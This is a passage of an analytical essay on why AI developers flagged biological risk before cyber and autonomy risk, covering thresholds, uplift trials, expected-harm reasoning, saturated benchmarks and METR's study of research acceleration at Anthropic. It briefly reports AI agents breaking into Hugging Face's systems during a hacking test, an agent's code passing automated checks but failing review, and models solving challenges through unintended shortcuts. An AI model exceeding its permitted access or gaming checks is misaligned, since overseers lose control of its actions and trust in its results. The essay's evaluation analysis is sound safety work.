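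There is also no agreed unit for comparing thresholds across domains. The biology threshold clearly required the model to do less by itself, but it may not have been lower in terms of harm. OpenAI applies the same definition of severe harm to all its categories and intends each High threshold to mark a significant increase in the risk of that harm. If OpenAI judged this correctly, the thresholds were level by its own measure, and a model has to do less in biology before the risk becomes serious. OpenAI describes the autonomy threshold differently, as a sign that self-improvement may be starting, so a model could reach it long before anyone came to harm.

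Google has gone furthest towards a common unit with its "expected harm", but it assesses that harm differently in each domain. It says its CBRN estimates are highly uncertain because there is little historical data. For cyber, it could study more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, estimate what each stage cost the attacker, and consider how much of that work AI could take over. For AI research, it did not estimate harm numerically.

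The threshold was lower for biology than for cyber and autonomy, measured by how much work the model must do alone. The difference is large enough to explain much of the order in which OpenAI's models reached the thresholds. The comparison needs a measure like this, which doesn't depend on the dates. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the fact that models reached biology's threshold first would be both the evidence that it was lower and the thing to be explained.

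A lower line for biology cannot explain why Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 but not the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic revised its policy twice between releasing Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and flagging Opus 4 in May, but its list of changes includes none to the lower of its CBRN thresholds. Both models faced the same written standard, and neither had clearly met it.

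## Did developers demand less proof before raising a biological flag?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had shown that its model was dangerous when it raised its first biological flag. If both companies accepted weaker evidence in biology than in cyber or autonomy, they could have flagged biology first even if capabilities and thresholds were equal across the three domains. In the earlier formula, k would be larger for biology.

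The written policies barely address how much doubt is too much. The evidence behind the individual decisions is more revealing.

### The trial behind the Opus 4 flag

In the weapons-planning trial, Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 from Claude Opus 4. Uplift here is the ratio of the average score with the model (63 percent) to the average score with the internet alone (25 percent). In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk.

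| Group | Average score | Uplift | Approximate 95% interval | Biological flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (earlier trial, regraded) | Not given | 1.53 | – | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 1.75 to 3.6 | Yes |

In the trial, Opus 4's uplift was below the limit of 2.8, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still considered the result close enough to the limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

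The groups were small, with only 8 to 10 people in each, so the true uplift could easily have been higher than 2.8. The intervals in the table are estimates that rest on two assumptions: that each group had nine people, and that the ± figures are standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores varied. Anthropic does not define them where it reports the scores. On these assumptions, the standard error of each average in the Opus 4 comparison is 13/√9, or 4.33 points. The relative error of the ratio is then

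√((4.33/25)² + (4.33/63)²) ≈ 0.186

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.186), or about 1.44, gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.75 to 3.6, which includes 2.8 but not 5. A reader with no prior view of the model would put the chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 at a little under 30 percent. The same calculation gives about half of one percent for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without a flag, so the trial separates the flagged model from the unflagged one.

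Other readings of the ± figures would widen the range. If they are 95 percent margins, the range runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. If they are standard errors, it runs from 0.8 to 7.5, which would include both no benefit and an uplift of 5. Anthropic could not exclude an uplift of 2.8 on any of these readings. With the same averages and spread, it would have needed more than 100 people in each group to exclude it.

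The upper mark was out of reach in this trial. The internet-only group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans from everyone with the model would have meant only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach too, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. With that control group, the trial could clear a model or leave its risk in doubt, but it could not show that a model was dangerous by Anthropic's own marks.

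Anthropic also set its thresholds cautiously. It considered written plans much weaker evidence about real attacks than physical work, but applied a similar uplift limit to both.

The other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. The model passed the upper mark on one of the two multi-step virology tasks, and several outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

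### A decision made in advance

Anthropic decided to put stronger safeguards on its next, most advanced model before it had these results. It made the decision after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and planned to apply the safeguards even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them with use. Anthropic noted that its policy always allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model required.

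The date of the biological flag therefore depended partly on Anthropic's release schedule. The tests still mattered, because they cleared Sonnet 4 and showed that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. But Anthropic did not need an alarming test result to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. It has described no similar advance decision to flag a model for cyber or autonomy risk, so the Opus 4 decision is good evidence that it was more willing to act on biological risk.

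The written standard of proof was the same for CBRN and automated research. To keep a model under the baseline safeguards, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to harm, test the model on them, try seriously to draw out its abilities, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round of tests. In all domains, Anthropic also gave its decision-makers the scores of any version it had tested during training, including unreleased ones.

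This shared standard did not lead to an autonomy flag in May 2025, because Opus 4 was far below the cutoffs for research. Claude Opus 4.6 is a better comparison. Anthropic left it unflagged in February 2026 despite growing doubts about the research threshold, whereas similar doubt about Opus 4 in biology had been enough for a flag. The cases differ, since a conclusion that has become harder to defend may still be defensible, but Anthropic seems to have tolerated more doubt about autonomy than about biology.

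There was no standard of proof to compare in cyber, where Anthropic had not set a threshold.

### ChatGPT agent and o3

OpenAI's first biological flag went to a product that did little better in biology than a model the company had released three months earlier without a flag. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI rated neither model High in any domain. But it warned that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known threats, and that it expected them to reach that threshold soon.

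OpenAI used the same four automated biology tests for ChatGPT agent in July:

| Test | o3, April | ChatGPT agent, July | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Above 20% in every category | Above 20% in every category | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | Above 40% | Above 40%, no better than earlier models | Average 40% |
| Faulty laboratory protocols, open-ended | 43% with browsing | Below 42% | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
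| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |

On the protocol questions, the figures published at the time put o3 just above the median expert and ChatGPT agent below. OpenAI later lowered o3's score after doing more to stop models from finding the answers online, and the revised figures put ChatGPT agent ahead of o3. Still, ChatGPT agent, which was flagged, had not matched the median expert on a test that o3, which was not flagged, had apparently passed.

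SecureBio found a clearer difference. It judged ChatGPT agent about as good as o3 at most tasks, but better at those requiring it to find and combine many sources. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison. On 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, chosen in a similar way, the agent did no better than o3.

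OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that had no safety training. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They were less worried about beginners, who would still need laboratory skills and judgment, though a resourceful and persistent beginner still concerned them. The agent made errors of detail that could set someone with some experience back by months.

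The claim that the two models were similar therefore holds for OpenAI's own tests, with a modest exception for literature research. OpenAI acknowledged that the improvement was incremental, but argued that each recent step might look minor and enough of them could still carry a model over the High threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because a company that asks only whether each model is much more dangerous than the last could cross any threshold without noticing.

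But the argument does not explain why OpenAI acted in July rather than April. If o3 was already close to the High threshold and OpenAI could not tell exactly where that threshold was, caution would have justified flagging o3 as well. In April, OpenAI compared o3 with experts on most of the tests, but it did not say what scores would have led to a High rating.

OpenAI had improved its safeguards by July. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach the High level. OpenAI thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough, even though its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make a weapon. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3 and used the experience to improve its monitoring and human review,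 so it did not have to build a protection system from nothing when it flagged ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the timing, but it fits the dates better than the small change in scores does.

### When a small chance of danger is enough

A developer could reasonably act on less evidence in one domain than in another. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, H is the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the safeguards, a developer that wants to minimise total expected losses should raise a flag when

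p × H > C

This is the same as flagging when p is greater than C/H. The probability needed to flag a model is therefore lower when the harm is greater or the safeguards are cheaper.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model without safeguards would do 10,000 units of harm in biology and 1,000 in cyber, and that safeguards would themselves do 10 units of harm in biology and 100 in cyber. If a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous in each domain, the expected harm without safeguards is 500 units in biology and 50 in cyber. The developer should therefore raise a flag for biology but not for cyber, where the safeguards would do more harm than they would be expected to prevent.

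| Domain | Harm H | Safeguard cost C | Flag if p is above | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| Cyber | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1.3 |
| Cyber with cheaper safeguards | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.3 |

The last column gives the k that the rule implies for the earlier formula. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation u, k is the number of standard deviations that leaves exactly the cutoff probability in the tail. A developer that flags at a 10 percent chance of danger adds 1.3u to the measured capability, and one that flags at 0.1 percent adds 3.1u. A developer applying the rule consistently would therefore use a higher k in biology.

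Anthropic was less cautious than the biology row implies. If the planning trial had been its only evidence and 2.8 the threshold, it would have flagged Opus 4 when there was a nearly 30 percent chance that the model exceeded the threshold, and cleared Sonnet 4 when the chance was about half a percent. Any cutoff between those two probabilities fits both decisions, but a cutoff of 0.1 percent would have required flagging Sonnet 4 too.

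Anthropic's public reasoning resembles the rule, though Anthropic never put numbers on it. The company described AI-assisted biological attacks as "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios. Kaplan told Perrigo that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. But H for cyber might be higher than in the example, because cyberattacks are so frequent.

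There is a more concrete case that biological flags were less burdensome to raise. Anthropic initially aimed its filters for Opus 4 only at biological weapons. Kaplan explained that the company was not trying to block every misuse of biology, since some weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic. Anthropic expected computing costs to rise moderately and false alarms to affect only a narrow range of traffic, so most customers would never notice the filters.

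In cyber, attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. A security team looks for flaws in its own software, scans networks and analyses malicious code, so a filter that stops an attacker from doing these things can also stop the team. When OpenAI flagged GPT-5.3-Codex, it began sending some high-risk requests to a less capable model and required people who often made such requests to verify their identity. GPT-5.3-Codex was a programming model, so these measures affected the work customers used it for.

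OpenAI found ways to limit the burden of its cyber safeguards, however. Logged-in users had monitored access to the advanced cyber capabilities by default, and a separate programme gave vetted defenders more reliable access. That moved cyber towards the last row of the table, where less burdensome safeguards justify a flag on weaker evidence. OpenAI describes these safeguards as the product of months of work, so it raised the cyber flag, like the biological one, when it had safeguards ready to deploy.

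Biology safeguards can also be burdensome. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed practical help on biology that could be used for good or harm, a category that can include vaccine research. It also used a second model to check the agent's answers. On examples chosen to be difficult, this monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous material, but about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

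Anthropic went much further with a later model, Claude Fable 5. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and some users had sessions stop during harmless work. Anthropic had deliberately blocked requests that were very likely benign as a safety margin, which it later reduced. The rule would predict this if p had risen. By then, Anthropic had found in tests that the model could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon, so it had reason to block more harmless requests than it had for Opus 4.

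The rule explains autonomy less well. Under the 2025 policy, a flag for automated research required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already built the security for Opus 4, and neither requirement would have made the model refuse ordinary customers' requests. If the burden of a flag had been the deciding factor, Anthropic should have readily raised one for autonomy once the tests became inconclusive. It did not, which suggests that it considered the danger less likely or less severe, or that it was not weighing burdens in this way at all.

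### A precautionary flag in cyber

OpenAI did not wait for proof before flagging models for either biological or cyber risk. It flagged GPT-5.3-Codex for cyber risk only because it could no longer rule out the capability. Greater caution about biology therefore does not by itself explain why OpenAI flagged biological risk first.

Some of the evidence suggested GPT-5.3-Codex was still short of the threshold. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, but one success in 16 attempts was enough to pass a scenario. Irregular found a clear improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex only in simulated network attacks, where the success rate rose from 68 to 86 percent. The two models were about level at finding and exploiting flaws and at evading detection. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.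 A company that required proof would not have flagged the model based on these results.

Both flags were precautionary, but OpenAI required more evidence for the cyber flag. It flagged ChatGPT agent for biological risk even though the model scored below the median expert on the protocol questions, because it thought a series of small improvements might have brought the model to the threshold. In cyber, OpenAI waited until a model had passed all of its tests before raising the flag, so it did not flag GPT-5.2-Codex.

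The effect on the dates was probably modest. If OpenAI had applied its biological reasoning to cyber, it might have flagged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 or GPT-5.2-Codex in December. A much earlier date would be hard to argue for, because GPT-5, released in August, did much worse in the simulated networks. ChatGPT agent was no better than o3 at hacking, and neither could complete OpenAI's two network scenarios in their normal form or with hints. A cyber flag in November or December would still have come four or five months after the biological one, so extra caution in biology can account for about two or three months of the nearly seven-month gap.

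It explains even less about self-improvement. OpenAI ruled out the High level for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering, each of which had taken a team more than a day to solve. OpenAI would have needed a very large k to flag a model on results like these.

### Critics and defenders

Sceptics can cite evidence that Anthropic itself published. In 2024, the company ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some with access to Claude and the others with only the internet, and found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which Anthropic took to mean that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. The protocols were basic, and with so few people, the pilot could not settle either question. Anthropic also acknowledged that its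 staff disagreed about the size of the risk and whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it.

This uncertainty is a problem for the expected-harm rule because, if H is large enough, even a tiny and poorly supported p will justify a flag. A developer could then use the rule to defend almost any precaution. Anthropic and OpenAI did not flag every capable model in 2025, since Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 and OpenAI cleared o3. But an outsider could not predict which model would be flagged next, because the companies published too little about how much doubt they would accept.

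A critic could also argue that OpenAI acted too late. Its reasons for flagging ChatGPT agent applied nearly as well to o3, which had been available for three months. OpenAI had put some of the new safeguards on o3 in the meantime. These reduced any danger from the delay, but they also suggest that the company was worried about o3 before it was willing to flag the model.

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran defends the July decision. Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it essential to take precautions before there is definitive evidence, and recommends OpenAI's approach to other developers. Teran is more reserved about the safeguards, saying it was not yet clear how well they would resist people trying to get around them, or how OpenAI would decide which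 researchers to trust with fewer restrictions.

The strongest argument for the companies is that they could undo a mistaken flag but not a pandemic. Proof would also have taken a long time. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, and the planning trial illustrates why, since a group of nine would have had to grow to more than 100. If Anthropic had released the model without safeguards while it ran such a trial, the public would have borne the risk.

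That defence would apply to cyber and autonomy as well, and in all three domains the developer decides how much doubt to accept. Perrigo reports critics' concern that companies judge their own compliance with these voluntary policies and could abandon them under competitive pressure. The expected-harm rule has the same weakness, because a developer pays much of C itself, in computing costs and lost customers, while other people would suffer most of H. The developer therefore has a reason to demand more proof before adding safeguards that would hurt its business, and that reason is stronger for a filter that obstructs programmers than for one that most customers never encounter.

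## Were biological capabilities easier to measure?

A popular explanation for the early biological flags is that developers had good tests for biology but not for other risks. A developer can give a model a few hundred biology questions and count the right answers, but there is no obvious test of whether a model can replace an AI researcher. OpenAI's rule of closely tracking only measurable risks gives this explanation some support.

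"Easier to measure" can mean that tests are easy to run and score, that they resemble the real danger, or that they stay informative when a model is near the threshold. A test can have one of these qualities without the others. A written driving test, for example, is easy to run and score but doesn't show whether someone can drive. Biology and hacking tests were both easy to run and score, but biology tests resembled the real danger less closely and were less informative near the threshold.

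| Domain | Cheap to run and score? | Close to the real danger? | Informative near the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Question sets yes, laboratory trials no | Question sets are weak stand-ins for laboratory work | Mostly not by May 2025 |
| Cyber | Yes | Closer, though simulated targets are easier than real ones | Yes, if developers keep building harder challenges |
| Autonomy | Coding tasks yes, the pace of research no | Coding tasks cover only part of research | Yes in 2025, much less from February 2026 |

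### Cheap questions about biology

In June 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight developers. It counted a test as a benchmark only if it used closed questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, 50 percent of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini, and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

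Meta reported that it had tested its models but gave almost no details. Epoch AI found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, half the developers in the review, had run any biological tests, even though cheap tests were available.

The three most common benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of WMDP, and parts of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about general biological research. Epoch AI suggested that developers kept using familiar benchmarks because reusing them is easier than writing new ones and lets developers compare models. But models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench.

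Neither WMDP nor LAB-Bench closely tested the ability to carry out a biological attack. Epoch AI thought that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, perhaps because the benchmark's main purpose was to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Some LAB-Bench questions ask a model to find an error that the test's designers inserted into a published protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

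Epoch AI considered the virology test much more informative. Anthropic treated it as saturated because its models had outscored the experts, but Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, since the best model had scored only 43.8 percent and it was implausible that half the questions were faulty. Scores have kept rising since. But Anthropic was using the test to rule out danger, and the test could no longer do that once models outscored the experts, even though scores could still rise.

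The experts' score is not a very reliable point of comparison either. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts who set the baselines for tests of this kind had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. A working virologist with a failed experiment would usually have more time and could ask colleagues for help.

Other kinds of biological test have similar problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple statistics, such as sequence length. Such a test may measure biological ability in one model and trivial pattern-matching in another.

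Epoch AI also found it hard to judge tests that were not public, such as Anthropic's weapons-planning trial. Anthropic kept the scoring guide secret and did not explain how its two thresholds for a significant additional risk, a fivefold uplift and a "raw uplift" of 0.8, were related. Epoch AI guessed that raw uplift was the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the score of the group that used the model. If so, the two thresholds are the same, because 1 − 1/5 is 0.8. Anthropic was still the most open of the eight developers. Epoch AI found no clear thresholds for individual tests in what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published.

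Epoch AI concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. That judgment is reasonable under a policy that requires developers to show their models are safe, but the same evidence would not have justified a flag under a policy that required proof of danger.

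### The cost of realistic biology tests

Laboratory trials measure the danger much more directly, but *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, calls such studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained" and says they cannot replace tests of the model alone. Epoch AI suggested running the trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. It also expected them to leave some doubt, because a trial may overstate the danger if it gives people a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, and understate it if a real attacker would work longer and with more determination.

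As late as December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues knew of few public, systematic attempts to measure uplift in a working laboratory. They recommended that future studies focus on how models help people, rather than mainly on statistical significance. That approach would suit small trials, which can show where people get stuck even with too few participants to estimate a success rate reliably.

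Assessing written plans is still a cheaper substitute for laboratory trials. In November 2026, Reflection AI described a small trial in which novices wrote a plan with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. Graders looked for 14 features that a workable plan should have. The company acknowledged that the trial covered a single threat and left out laboratory skill, troubleshooting and access to materials. It was only beginning laboratory trials for more capable models. Because both groups had a capable model, the trial could show what Beam would add to the existing danger, but not how large that danger already was.

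*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is a harder automated test of biology. It gave AI agents three tasks that require both biology and programming, such as writing code for a robot that handles liquids. Unusually, the researchers also checked some of the answers in a laboratory, where scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA on a real robot. This makes the benchmark a better guide to practical ability than a set of questions. But every agent tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, so the benchmark was already of little use for ruling out danger when it was published.

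### How a saturated test brings a flag forward

A rule-out test is useful only while some models fail it. Once every new model passes, the developer can no longer use the test to show that any of them is safe, even if none is dangerous.

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its next model is dangerous, and that it flags any model with more than a 5 percent chance of being so. A dangerous model always passes the test, and a safe one passes with probability f. A model that fails must therefore be safe. For a model that passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

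0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8f)

| Test | Safe models that pass (f) | Chance that a passing model is dangerous | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10% | 71% | 10% |
| Ageing | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Saturated | 100% | 20% | 100% |

As the test ages, a pass becomes weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because more safe models pass too. Yet the developer flags more and more models. Once the test is saturated, the developer is left with its initial guess of 20 percent, which is above its cutoff, so it flags every model whatever the result. If it introduced a harder test that only 10 percent of safe models passed, it could again clear the other 90 percent of safe models.

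In the earlier formula, u has grown while c has stayed the same. This makes the developer flag a model sooner only if it treats doubt as a reason to act.

Epoch AI thought that low scores on biology benchmarks were reassuring but high scores were highly ambiguous, and that this was probably part of the reason for Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.

The question sets alone cannot have been enough to flag a model, though, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the virology test without being flagged. Anthropic could still use the planning trial and the multi-step virology tasks to clear Sonnet 4, but not Opus 4, and it had no harder test of how much a model helps novices that Opus 4 might have failed.

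### Harder hacking tests

Capture-the-flag challenges are as easy to score as multiple-choice questions, because a computer can check the result. When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Automatic scoring does not check how the model got the answer. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had solved two hard challenges through unintended shortcuts. It counted both as solved because its experts read the records and judged that the model could probably have solved them the intended way.

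With those two included, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. With only this set, Google would have been in much the same position as Anthropic was with the virology test. The model had solved nearly every challenge, but the challenges covered individual steps, such as exploiting a known flaw, so the results did not show that it could carry out a whole attack.

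But Google had expected the older set to become too easy for models and had worked with an outside partner on 13 harder challenges. Each simulates a complete attack, in which a model might have to explore a target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind the target and then exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 from start to finish, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was still below the cyber threshold.

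The strength of that result depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time would fail all of ten attempts about 5 percent of the time. With 200 attempts, a model that succeeds only 1.5 percent of the time has about the same chance of failing them all. Failing all 13 challenges makes even moderate ability unlikely, although Google called the results preliminary and has not said how many attempts it made on the new set.

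Google's harder cyber challenges therefore gave it a reason to say that a model was still below the threshold after the model had passed the older tests, and this better measurement delayed a possible cyber flag. No biology test gave Anthropic such a reason in May 2025.

Developers can also make cyber tests more realistic than biology tests, since attacking software in a controlled setting is very close to attacking it for real. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra rested partly on working exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. No responsible developer could run an equivalent biology test, because that would mean making the weapon. But realistic hacking tests carry their own risks, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during one.

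Harder tests are available only if someone builds them in time. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's February 2026 model had saturated the company's cyber tests as well. This did not lead to a cyber flag because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. A saturated test can lead to an earlier flag only if the policy requires the developer to respond to the result.

### Autonomy, from coding tasks to company records

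In 2025, developers could still rule out dangerous autonomy with coding and research tasks. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven RE-Bench problems, omitting two that needed internet access. The model had 16 attempts at each problem, with a two-hour limit per attempt. Because these tasks cover a small part of what AI researchers do, Google reasoned that a model with low scores on them was unlikely to speed up AI progress much. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score was well below the alert threshold, and Claude Opus 4 had also fallen short on Anthropic's tests in May.

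The autonomy tests were no more realistic than the biology ones, but they were still informative because models failed them. Researchers had inexpensive tests in both domains, but only the autonomy tests were still hard enough to rule out dangerous capabilities. This helps explain why the models flagged for biological risk in 2025 were not also flagged for autonomy risk.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic could no longer use its usual tests to rule out the research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6, and that it released the model based on a survey of sixteen employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the other evidence behind Anthropic's finding, most of which was not public. This evidence included internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

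METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR had also found in its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The best-known example is a trial by METR (2025), in which software developers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automated checks but very rarely passed a manual review, so even automated checks, the easy part of autonomy testing, can be misleading.

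The trial used tools from early 2025, and today's models would probably do much better, but the trial has become difficult to repeat. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described new data on how AI affects developers' speed and warned that the comparison was no longer reliable. Some developers did not want to work without AI, and others ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how long any one task had taken.

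Surveys are easier to run. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. On average, they estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the gap between how much people feel AI helps and how much it actually helps. METR thought the highest estimates were probably exaggerated.

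### Inside Anthropic's records

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an attempt to do better than tests and surveys. To find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR measured the company rather than any one model.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. That is more than half a year of one person's work for one company and one domain. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free for the data analysis.

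METR held about 15 interviews with staff and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR explaining that it also saw training measurements, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it neither asked for nor received access to them.

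The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025. METR also knew when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which outsiders who see only product launches cannot do.

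| Method | Estimated pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable benchmark analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. It was much more cautious about employees' own impressions. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Even if they were right, experiments still have to wait for training runs, and many produce nothing useful.

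The assessment comes closer to measuring the danger than any coding test does, because the worry about autonomy is that AI progress will speed up. But it was not precise enough to settle whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, which includes a doubling in the pace of progress. METR's plausible range runs from well below a doubling to well above it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two, while METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, which no available method could distinguish from 2.

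The benchmarks in the index are increasingly saturated and consist of well-specified tasks, so it is unclear how far the acceleration extends to more open-ended work. Outsiders also cannot check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

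Experts who had seen the evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold "has already been crossed". Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, but on the basis of future models.

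Poor measurement contributed to a flag in biology, but not in autonomy. When Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer clear models in February 2026, it relied on a survey instead and did not flag autonomy risk. When a test is saturated, a developer can choose whether to flag a model unless its policy or its own caution determines the choice.

### SecureBio's argument that biology is harder to measure

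SecureBio, which designs biological tests, argues that biological risk is "harder to observe, measure, and understand than cyber risk". It makes this argument in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay written after Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had alarmed governments. A "Bio Mythos" moment would be the arrival of a model with comparably dangerous abilities in biology, which SecureBio thinks has yet to happen.

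SecureBio's main reason is that a model can attack computers directly, whereas in biology a person has to do the physical work. A tester can see whether a hack succeeds, but cannot easily isolate what a model contributed to laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually as models help people more, with no single clear threshold. Policymakers may be surprised by when it arrives and disagree about whether it has.

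SecureBio has an interest in this conclusion because it makes biological tests and wants government support for independent testing. The conclusion also makes cyber evaluation look more settled than it was, since Anthropic had not decided on a cyber threshold and OpenAI did not consider its own benchmarks sufficient proof. The warning signs are also easier to call clear after Mythos than they were before it.

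The central contrast still holds, but SecureBio's own index of biological ability shows how difficult measurement is. The index combines several benchmarks into one score, and some newer models score lower than older ones from the same developer because their safeguards make them refuse questions. An outside tester may mistake a more cautious model for a less capable one. Developers can avoid this by testing versions without safety training. But a reader of the essay asked how anyone could show that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and that question applies to those versions too.

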